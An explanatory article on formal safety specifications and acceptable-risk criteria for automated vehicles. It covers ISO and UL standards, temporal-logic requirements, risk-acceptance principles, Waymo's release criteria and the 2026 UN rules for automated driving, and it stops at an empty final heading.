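# Formal Safety Specifications and Risk Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

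## What does it mean to state safety as a risk condition?

A formal safety specification states what an autonomous vehicle or robot must do, or must never do, precisely enough for engineers to design to it and for someone else to check it. "The car must drive safely" is too vague to qualify. Two very different statements that do qualify, with invented numbers, are "the car must never come within one metre of a pedestrian" and "the fleet must cause at most one serious injury per ten million hours of driving". Both are risk conditions, meaning precise statements that a system must satisfy to keep risk within a limit. The subject draws on automotive standards, traffic law, probability and mathematical logic, and covers robots that work near people as well as cars.

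Human drivers manage without such statements. Traffic law asks them to take "reasonable care", and an examiner decides during a driving test whether they did. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in a highway code leaves the text as ambiguous as before. Someone has to settle the interpretation and write it down before software can follow it. Manufacturers now need the result for regulators too, because UN rules reported in June 2026 require them to demonstrate that their automated driving system poses "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026).

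An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while active, performs the whole driving task without a human driver. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. On the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, an ADS begins at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system also handles its own failures, and a level 5 system does so with no restriction on where it drives. Every ADS below level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its makers designed it. An aircraft maker can rely on the pilot to avoid extreme weather, but an ADS has no pilot. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) therefore argues that an ADS must enforce the limits of its ODD itself and have an acceptably safe response when a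 sudden change in conditions pushes it outside them.

### From hazard to risk

Under the broad definition that standards bodies share across industries, harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pedestrian to show how a hazard leads to harm. Any car in traffic could hit a pedestrian, but the hazard stays latent until the car behaves wrongly, say by failing to slow down, while a pedestrian is nearby. This combination is a hazardous event, and it leads to harm if nothing brings it under control. Severity is an estimate of how bad the harm would be, from a bruise to a death, and risk combines severity with the probability of the harm.

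The same chain gives a way to estimate the probability. It depends on how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, how much of the time someone is exposed to it, and how often the event escapes control. In the simplest case these multiply:

$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{exposed}} \times p_{\text{uncontrolled}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a car fails to slow down when it should once in every 1,000 hours, that a pedestrian is close ahead for 1% of driving time, and that the pedestrian jumps clear nine times out of ten and is otherwise injured. The rate of harm is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one injury per million hours. Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent, and on real roads they often are not. If a camera performs worst at dusk outside a busy station, it fails more often where there are many pedestrians, so the true rate will be higher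 than the product.

### What the standards mean by "safe"

Engineers define safety as freedom from a certain kind of risk, and the kind they choose determines how demanding the definition is. Nolte and colleagues distinguish an absolute notion of safety, which means no risk at all, from a relative one, which means sufficiently little risk. Dictionaries lean towards the absolute notion. No vehicle in open traffic can satisfy it, because developers cannot foresee every situation, and a car cautious enough to come close would be of little use as transport. Engineers in the field have therefore largely settled on the relative notion, which they express as "absence of unreasonable risk". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, records this consensus and warns against encouraging anyone to expect "zero risk".

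ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Functional safety means safety from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition (ISO, 2018). Koopman and Widen show how the standard's definitions build on one another. Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, harm is physical injury to persons, and a hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour. Together, these definitions roughly mean that a car is safe when no malfunction of its electronics threatens people with injury so likely and so severe that society would find it morally unacceptable. The other terms are technical, but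 deciding which risks are unacceptable requires a moral judgement outside engineering.

In practice, analysts rate each hazard for severity, exposure and how easily someone could control the situation. They use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), which determines how much protection the design needs. The controllability rating is hard to apply when the vehicle has no human driver.

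ISO 26262 also takes for granted that a car which does what its designers intended is safe. An ADS can break that assumption with every component in perfect order. In an example from ISO 21448, the companion standard that ISO (2022) published for this problem, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Nothing has failed; the perception was simply not good enough. The subject of ISO 21448 is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, which may be silent about some situation, or in performance, as with a sensor of limited range. The specific circumstance that activates it is a triggering condition. The definitions of risk and unreasonable risk carry over unchanged from ISO 26262. The definition of hazard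 does not: "malfunctioning behaviour" of a component system becomes "hazardous behaviour" of the vehicle, whatever the cause. (ISO has since marked the 2018 vocabulary for revision, so some of this wording may change.)

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that run without human supervision, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Safe" means having an acceptable risk once protective measures are in place, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk set out in the safety case itself. This definition works better as an obligation on the manufacturer to state and defend a level of risk than as a threshold, which would be circular. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard contains no acceptable risk levels and no pass/fail criteria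 for safety. UL 4600 also counts more kinds of loss than ISO 26262, including property damage and animal deaths.

Adding up the risks of separate hazards can also change whether a vehicle is judged safe. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this, whereas UL 4600 strongly recommends a total for the whole vehicle. If a vehicle has 300 unrelated hazards, each with a rate of one injury per hundred million hours, an analyst might well accept any one of them. Together they produce three injuries per million hours, and people on the street are exposed to that total.

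None of the three standards gives a number for "unreasonable" or "acceptable" risk. The UN regulation for level 3 systems and the EU regulation for fully automated vehicles use a comparison instead, under which a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. There is a separate dispute about which comparison or number is right.

### Specification, verification and validation

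Sogokon and colleagues use "specification" to mean a description of what a system should do. A specification is formal when it is written in a mathematical language in which each sentence has exactly one meaning. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification is safe in use. A system can pass verification and still be dangerous. In one of ISO's examples, the specification for an adaptive cruise control describes the following distance incompletely, so the car drives too close to the one in front, even though the software may do everything the specification requires.

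In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) survey formal methods, the mathematical techniques used to specify and verify these systems. They argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough to establish that an autonomous robot is correct. Formal proofs are also limited, because their value depends on how well the property being proved is stated and how accurately the world is modelled.

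### Two cars in one lane

Consider two cars travelling one behind the other in the same lane of a city street, each at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). An ADS drives the rear car, which should not hit the car in front. There are two different ways to turn that into a requirement.

One is a constraint on behaviour. Let $g(t)$ be the gap between the bumpers at time $t$. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit, the box symbol $\square$ means "always", and the constraint reads

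$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\; g(t) \ge d_{\min}$$

The safety condition is that the gap between the two cars is at least $d_{\min}$ at every moment from now on. This minimum has to depend on the cars' speeds, because a gap that suits them at 15 m/s would be far too large when both are waiting at a red light. It also depends on how hard the front car might brake, how soon the rear car reacts and how hard the rear car can brake.

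The other is a limit on risk. Let $N(T)$ be the number of rear-end collisions with injuries in $T$ hours of such driving, and $\mathbb{E}$ the expected value, or long-run average. The requirement is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(T)]}{T} \le \lambda_{\max}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is a maximum rate of injuries per hour. Aviation has long worked this way; Sogokon and colleagues cite American guidance for drones that ties acceptable risk to the fatality rates of general aviation, in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. This formula does not mention gaps, speeds or brakes, and leaves the designer free to keep the rate down by any means.

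Compliance with the gap constraint and the risk limit has to be checked differently. A recording of one trip is enough to check whether the car kept the gap constraint on that trip. If $g(t)$ dips below $d_{\min}$ for even a tenth of a second, the car broke it. Showing that the car keeps the constraint on every trip still takes a proof or a great deal of testing. The risk limit applies to an average over very many trips, so a car that meets it may still crash on any one of them. Suppose $\lambda_{\max}$ is one injury per million hours. A fleet exactly at the limit has a 99.9% chance of getting through its first 1,000 hours without an injury, and a fleet ten times worse has a 99.0% chance, so 1,000 hours without an injury barely helps to distinguish the two.

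A vehicle can satisfy a constraint on its behaviour without meeting a risk limit, and vice versa. A driver who tailgates for ten minutes breaks any sensible gap constraint but usually gets home unharmed, and a fleet could do a fair amount of this while staying under a loose risk limit. A car that always keeps its distance can still be hit from behind, or hit a cyclist whom the constraint doesn't cover. Engineers generally want to meet both requirements, and use the constraints to reduce risk. ISO 21448 uses the term "acceptance criterion" for both physical parameters that mark a behaviour as hazardous and a maximum number of incidents per hour. It uses a separate term, "validation target", for the evidence that would support a claim to have met the criterion, such as an endurance run of a specified number of hours with no hazardous behaviour.

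A third term, "minimal risk condition", is similar in wording but refers to a state of the vehicle, as in "the car is in good condition". The June 2020 version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, describes it as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an ADS brings the vehicle when it cannot complete its trip. UN drafters use "mitigated risk condition" for much the same thing, and expect it to end with the vehicle fully stopped and the parking brake on. A car can violate a risk condition by reaching its minimal risk condition, for instance by stopping just past a blind bend. Where and how it should stop is a separate design problem.

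### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" more narrowly than car makers do. For them, a safety property has the form "nothing bad happens", and the gap constraint is a standard example. Its counterpart, a liveness property, has the form "something good eventually happens", written in temporal logic with a diamond symbol, $\lozenge$. A safety property is easy to satisfy by doing nothing. A rear car that never leaves its parking space will never hit the car in front, so it would satisfy a specification made only of prohibitions.

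That might seem to be a complaint about usefulness and not about safety, but inactivity can be dangerous as well. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash and got in the way of emergency crews. City responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, a count that the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these cases harmed a person, but a delayed ambulance or fire engine is a risk on any reasonable understanding of the word. (Whether the standards' definitions should expand to cover such cases is a matter of dispute.)

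The safety requirements that engineers write contain both kinds of property. Many say that whenever $P$ happens, $Q$ must eventually follow, or $\square(P \rightarrow \lozenge Q)$. For example, if the forward radar fails, the car must come to a stop. Sogokon and colleagues add stability, strict deadlines and the absence of oscillation. Their example of oscillation comes from oil drilling, where a bit that keeps sticking and slipping can ruin the pipe. Someone who thought of safety only as a list of forbidden states could overlook all of these requirements.

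"Eventually" has a practical defect, which is that no finite recording can ever refute it; the car that has not stopped yet may still stop later. Engineers therefore attach a deadline. For the two cars, the rear car's job could be to reach the next junction within $T$ seconds while keeping its distance throughout:

$$(\lozenge_{[0,T]}\; \text{at junction}) \;\land\; (\square_{[0,T]}\; g(t) \ge d_{\min})$$

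The symbol $\land$ means "and". Sogokon and colleagues call requirements of this form "reach-avoid". With the deadline, a monitor in the car can detect a breach of either half, when the gap becomes too small or when $T$ runs out before the car reaches the junction.

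## How much risk is acceptable, and compared with what?

The risk limit for the two cars in one lane used the symbol $\lambda_{\max}$ without giving it a value. Most methods for choosing that value are older than automated driving. EN 50126, a European railway safety standard whose development began in the 1990s, describes three principles, ALARP, MEM and GAMAB. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies each of them to self-driving cars on German motorways. A fourth principle, positive risk balance, grew out of German debate about automated cars.

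### ALARP, MEM and GAMAB

Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) identifies ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as the main criterion for acceptable risk in the UK. Under ALARP, risks above an upper boundary are unacceptable, and risks below a lower boundary need no further reduction. Between the two, people may run a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided they have made it as low as is reasonably practicable. EN 50126 gives no figures for the boundaries, so Junietz and colleagues take theirs from an engineering consultancy, Risk & Reliability Associates. Their upper boundary is about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road. The lower one is about 10⁻⁷, the chance of being struck by lightning.

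Between those boundaries, a developer has to weigh cost against benefit. In a hypothetical example, a better radar adds $500 to the price of a car and lowers the chance that the car ever kills someone by 5 in 100,000. Fitting it to every car costs $10 million for each death avoided. Whether a manufacturer may reasonably leave it out depends on how much society will spend to save a life, which ALARP does not specify.

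Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a criterion that bases acceptable risk on the death rates of the general population. A person's yearly risk of dying is lowest at about age ten, and under EN 50126 no single technical system may expose anyone to more than one twentieth of that minimum. The fraction allows for people being exposed to several technical systems at once. Recent mortality tables give a limit of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year. EN 50126 used death rates from the 1980s, which gave a limit about four times higher. Falling child mortality has therefore made the criterion stricter, independent of any change in trains or cars.

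GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "generally at least as good as") is the rule that a new system may carry no more risk than the equivalent system already in use. It yields a number only if an equivalent exists and somebody has counted its accidents. For a motorway autopilot, Junietz and colleagues use manual driving on the autobahn as the equivalent. Their figures imply a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per kilometre, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at their assumed average speed of 100 km/h.

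### Human driving as the benchmark

Positive risk balance goes back to an ethics commission that advised Germany's transport ministry in 2017. The commission held that the state should not license automated systems unless they can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If they meet this condition, the harm that technology cannot avoid may be acceptable. The principle resembles GAMAB with the human driver as the existing system, but it requires an improvement, whereas GAMAB requires only equal safety. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety ever since.

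The benchmark it needs is the death rate of human driving. For the United States, the newest full-year figure comes from the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, counting pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in vehicles. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is

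$$\frac{1.10}{10^{8}\ \text{miles}} \times 30\ \frac{\text{miles}}{\text{hour}} = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{deaths per hour}$$

or one death in about three million hours of driving. The rate for 2024 was 1.19, which rounds to 1.2 and gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a target set on that basis would already be too lax. For the first half of 2026 the estimate is lower still, at 1.02 per 100 million miles, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports. That figure is not yet a new benchmark, because the second half of the year tends to be deadlier. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

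The table puts the four principles on one scale. The hourly figures for ALARP and MEM assume someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car, which is an invented number.

| Principle | Benchmark | Limit | Approximate rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper boundary | Risk of dying on the road | 10⁻⁴ per person per year | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ALARP, lower boundary | Lightning | 10⁻⁷ per person per year | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
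| MEM | Mortality at about age ten | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| GAMAB | Manual driving on the autobahn | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per km | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Positive risk balance | All US driving, 2025 | Below 1.10 per 100 million miles | Below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The ALARP and MEM rows limit the risk to an individual, whereas the other two count deaths or fatal accidents per hour of driving, so the last column allows only rough, order-of-magnitude comparisons. Even so, MEM is about forty times stricter than parity with the average American driver, and the principles provide no basis for choosing between the two.

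The average American driver is also an unfair comparison for most automated vehicles. Koopman and Widen give the example of a new vehicle with the latest safety equipment driving on empty city streets in good weather. The average driver it is compared with has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow, at twilight or drunk. Road type alone makes a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times that on the turnpike.

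The German and American figures above also show that a manufacturer free to choose the unit can make the same record look better or worse. Per kilometre, the US average is about 4.5 times the autobahn rate, so a motorway autopilot that only matched the US average could be several times deadlier than the German drivers it replaced. Per hour, the ratio is only a little over two, because autobahn traffic covers about twice the distance in the same time.

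A comparison can also make the software look safer than it is by including the benefit of other equipment. Suppose (again with invented figures) that automatic emergency braking cuts deaths by 20% and the self-driving software then raises them by 12.5%. The car's death rate is 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9 times that of an older fleet without the braking. Its maker could advertise a 10% improvement, even though owners would be safer driving the car themselves. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite Goodall's analysis, in which early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, after adjustment. The feature needed constant human supervision, so the result is weak evidence about driverless cars, but the same accounting problem applies to them.

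People also disagree about how much safer than a human driver is safe enough. A 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that a 10% improvement justifies deployment, which would mean about 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on the 2025 figures. Koopman and Widen contrast this with a study by Liu, Yang and Xu, which found that people might tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted. A hundredfold improvement would mean about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a stricter limit than MEM.

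### Who bears the risk

A passenger chooses to ride in an automated car and benefits from it, but a cyclist in the next lane does not. Research on risk acceptance, much of it from the 1970s and 1980s when nuclear power was the main concern, found that this difference strongly affects how much risk people accept. They accept a risk of death of around 10⁻⁵ per year at work, but only about 10⁻⁶ from dangers imposed on them. They set almost no limit on risks they take voluntarily. Junietz and colleagues divide these figures by four to reflect today's lower mortality, and set separate limits for users, passers-by and society.

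For users they add the MEM allowance to the existing autobahn risk. At 4,000 km of motorway driving a year, this gives

$$1.5 \times 10^{-9} + \frac{2.5 \times 10^{-6}}{4000} \approx 2.15 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per km}$$

which is about 40% above the risk of driving manually. The argument is that users gain a benefit and may accept some extra danger for it. That flatly contradicts positive risk balance, at least for the people inside the car.

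Under this scheme, the new dangers from automated cars should together give a passer-by an annual risk of death of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The limit for each car therefore depends on how many there are. If automated cars make up a share $\mu$ of traffic, each may pose a risk of at most $6.25 \times 10^{-11}/\mu$ per kilometre. At a share of 1%, this limit is looser than the one for users, and at 10% it is less than half the present autobahn rate. The two limits are equal when Germany has about 1.6 million automated cars.

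For society as a whole, Junietz and colleagues would accept a slight rise in motorway deaths while the technology is new, by one standard deviation of the recent trend, or about 23 fatal accidents a year. By the time every car is automated, the rate would have to be three standard deviations below that trend. They add that people may still reject a risk that is acceptable in theory, particularly if a fatal crash happens in the first few days.

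### A budget for each kind of harm

A death rate for the whole fleet doesn't cover injuries, and a team working on pedestrian detection cannot design to it directly. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose a way to break down the acceptable risk. The developer first sorts harm into classes by severity, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and gives each class a budget, which is the highest frequency at which the fleet may cause that harm. The scheme can also include classes for incidents that only frighten people or dent bodywork.

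The developer then sorts every possible incident into types, such as "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h". Some collisions of a given type kill, and others only injure. Let $f_k$ be the rate of incident type $k$, $s_{jk}$ the share of those incidents that cause harm of class $j$, and $B_j$ the budget for that class. The requirement is

$$\sum_{k} s_{jk}\, f_k \le B_j \quad \text{for every class } j$$

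In an invented example, the budget is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a little under a third of the US benchmark, and there are only two types of incident, fast collisions that are fatal 10% of the time and slow ones that are fatal 1% of the time. If each type gets half the budget, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, fast collisions may occur up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour (once in two million hours) and slow ones up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour (once in 200,000 hours).

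Suppose there is also a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, and that 40% of fast collisions and 10% of slow ones cause such injuries. At the rates just chosen, fast collisions cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour and slow ones cause 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the total of 7 × 10⁻⁷ is over budget. One remedy is to cut slow collisions to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which brings severe injuries down to exactly 5 × 10⁻⁷ and leaves deaths at 8 × 10⁻⁸, below their budget. The engineers' safety goal for each type of collision is then to keep its rate below the limit for that type.

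Warg and colleagues do not set the budgets, which they treat as a matter for society, customers and the state of the art. They also warn that dividing a budget is partly an ethical decision. If children were harder to avoid than adults, a developer could meet a very low limit on total deaths by allotting all the permitted deaths to collisions with children, which hardly anyone would accept.

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation separately, without a risk budget shared across all hazards. A malfunction that could kill someone in a common situation that nobody could control requires integrity level D. Hazards that are less severe, less common or easier to control require a less strict level or none.

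The ISO 26262 analysis works tolerably well for a component that a human driver uses, such as a brake. Warg and colleagues argue that it suits an automated driving system (ADS) badly. Suppose a fault limits a car to braking at 4 m/s². A human driver who expects more may hit someone, and analysts can estimate from ordinary traffic how often a driver needs to brake harder than that. An ADS that detects the fault can slow down and leave a longer gap. How often it needs to brake hard depends on how it is designed to drive, so exposure, an input to the analysis, is partly a result of the design. The list of situations to analyse is also practically endless.

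They also object to how levels are assigned when engineers split a goal into parts. Each software element that contributes to a level A goal inherits level A. In theory, a manufacturer could still claim level A for a goal with thousands of such elements, even though thousands of separate faults could defeat it. With frequencies, engineers would add up the elements' contributions and see whether the total exceeded the limit for the goal.

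The quantitative norm has its own difficulties. Warg and colleagues can claim that their list of incident types is complete because they define the types so that every conceivable incident falls into one of them. But the list doesn't show how those incidents arise. The method sets safety goals without analyzing situations and failures, so engineers still have to do that analysis when they try to meet the goals. Estimating what share of each type of incident is fatal also requires good accident data. Warg and colleagues concede that even the types are harder to define for incidents in which the automated car disturbs other traffic without hitting anything.

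### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, judges safety by several acceptance criteria rather than one number. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains why the company's staff think several are necessary. Harm can come from the vehicle's architecture (a blind spot between sensors), its driving behaviour (passing too close to a cyclist) or the running of the service (a badly secured load). For behaviour alone, the criteria should together cover five dimensions: the severity of possible harm, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, the kind of skill involved, whether the system was working normally, and whether a criterion can be applied to single events or only to totals.

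Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new version of its system. Six deal purely with driving:

- avoiding collisions in conflicts that other road users start, measured against a behavioural benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver
- predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, measured against an adjusted human benchmark
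- improper stops, slowing and strandings
- compliance with traffic rules
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users
- performance in situations with a high potential for injury

The other six go beyond driving behaviour to cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, the worst plausible consequences of known bugs, the management of open risks, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Several assess how thorough a process is rather than how well the car performs.

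Waymo sets a target for each of the twelve criteria beforehand, and a named owner reports the result. A committee of senior leaders weighs the reports together, without a formula, and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Favarò and colleagues call this a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk". No criterion outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though individual events have blocked deployments. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage or a slower rollout in some cities. A mileage cap limits the total harm but leaves the rate per hour unchanged, much as a small market share does in the German scheme for passers-by.

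Waymo's 2025 paper says that a fully quantitative sum of all the risks is not currently achievable, whereas Warg and colleagues want one budget to cover every cause. Waymo has a point about some of its criteria. For example, nobody has a trustworthy frequency for successful cyberattacks on a robotaxi fleet. But judgement by committee is hard for outsiders to check. The paper describes what Waymo looks at before a release, but it contains no targets, so readers can't tell how much risk the company accepts. Waymo says that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

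### Is a lower total enough?

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition. What they dispute is that a lower total of deaths is sufficient. One reason is that a fleet can lower the total while moving risk from some people to others. They quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Write $h_i$ for the harm to group $i$, say pedestrians or car occupants. Positive risk balance looks only at the sum:

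$$\sum_i h_i^{\text{ADS}} < \sum_i h_i^{\text{human}}$$

A rule against transferring risk has to hold for each group separately:

$$h_i^{\text{ADS}} \le h_i^{\text{human}} \quad \text{for every group } i$$

Goodall's vehicle passes the first test by 900 lives but fails the second. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended a rule similar to the second test, that no category of road user should face more harm than before. Applying this rule requires a sensible list of groups, because testing many groups makes false alarms likely. If 20 groups are tested independently, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse off even if the vehicle harms none of them more than human drivers do.

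If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, a court will consider whether that particular act was negligent. Criminal and civil law do not let a person offset a death against lives saved elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer driver more leniently. Regulators tend to take the same approach. In 2022 Tesla had to recall cars, regardless of their overall crash rate, because their software let them roll through stop signs.

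Avoiding legal blame is not enough either. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that brakes so unexpectedly that other drivers rear-end its cars twice as often as human-driven ones, though the robotaxis are never legally at fault. They would require a fleet to beat human drivers both on crashes it causes and on all crashes.

They raise equity concerns about testing as well as deployment. A company that tests prototypes in a poor neighbourhood puts residents at risk who would probably receive less compensation for injuries than people elsewhere. Deploying an immature system so that it can learn exposes current road users to risk for the benefit of future ones.

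The case for judging by total deaths is that deaths prevented are real even though nobody can name the people saved. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. If automated vehicles did all the driving and were 10% safer, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year, and Kalra and Groves argue that waiting for a nearly perfect system gives up such gains. Junietz and colleagues cite aviation in support. At first, each new generation of airliner had a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying, but within five to ten years it had the lowest rate. They suggest that progress would have stopped if regulators had demanded proof of superiority in advance.

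The aviation record shows that safety can improve greatly after a poor start. It is a weaker precedent for city streets, because trained crews supervised the automation on airliners and the people most at risk had chosen to fly. Koopman and Widen also point out that the future benefit is only hoped for, and that nobody knows whether or when a given system will become safer than a human.

They acknowledge that some of their own proposals would lead to more deaths. To avoid deliberately transferring risk, they suggest that a car about to crash should never steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They defend the rule because it is easy to define and implement, and there is not yet agreement on a better one.

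Favarò and colleagues (2025) call the opposition between totals and single events a "false choice" because a developer can and should measure both. They are right about measurement, but measuring both does not settle what the safety board should do with a release that lowers total injuries but does slightly worse around cyclists. Waymo leaves such cases to judgement.

Another answer is to give each extra condition its own limit. The quantitative risk norm could do this for risk transfer, with a separate budget for harm to pedestrians. *Automated driving safety validation* (2020), a working paper by two French government directorates, the Direction générale des infrastructures, des transports et de la mer and the Direction générale de l'énergie et du climat, includes rules that have no obvious number. It requires that automated vehicles not raise the level of risk, and it adds safety rules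 that apply whether or not anyone can quantify their effect. One rule forbids relying only on sensors that work by the same physical principle to perceive anything that matters for safety. A car that detected pedestrians only with cameras would therefore fail, even if it had an excellent record.

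## What do laws and standards require of automated vehicles?

Most regulators let manufacturers propose an acceptable level of risk and then defend it. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes technical rules for road vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on the draft rules, notes that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single "bright-line" measure of performance. A safety case is the manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe enough, which an authority then reviews.

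### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum voted twice on identical texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, in which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. The US, Canada and China, which never joined the 1958 agreement, were among the 13 parties that voted for the global regulation, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

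Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement, meaning at least 13, object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026. This timing matches the January 2027 date that a UN official gave AFP for the rules, whereas UN News reported that they would take effect roughly one month after the vote.

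The global regulation has no equivalent date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum's vote establishes a global technical regulation. Each party to the 1998 agreement then starts its own process to put some or all of it into national law, and a party that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why. The vote in June therefore created no new duty for companies selling cars in the United States.

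### What the UN rules ask for

Every ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, quotes several more specific duties from the draft. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", it "shall comply with traffic rules", and after a collision the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the final amendments to Regulation 185 mostly changed numbering and punctuation, but they also affected the provisions on fallback and data recording.

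The strictness of the rule against causing collisions depends on what "cause" means. A robotaxi hit by another driver while waiting at a red light has not caused the collision. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, lawyers could argue either way. The Alliance objects that an absolute prohibition does not account for obscured sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping.

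GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal from SAE, an engineering society, that would make the rule easier to apply. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision involving the ADS in road testing before approval. If the ADS had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show that it had dealt with the problem. On this reading, the rule is closer to a duty to investigate and repair than to a ban on crashing. According to a Japanese paper for the drafting group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the root cause may be difficult to find in "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making and engineers can see little of how it reached a decision.

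The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks during development and after the vehicles are on the road. These procedures must cover suppliers too. The manufacturer must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. For simulations, the draft requires it to provide the qualifications of individual staff.

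Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The reporting thresholds are concrete, such as an injury that needs medical attention or damage that requires a tow, but they don't define when a vehicle fails. The Alliance complains that the injury threshold could cover someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage.

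The lack of pass/fail criteria elsewhere is deliberate. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods. The draft made authorities' own tests optional and did not precisely define the scenarios. Some other gaps look accidental. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

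### How careful is a careful driver?

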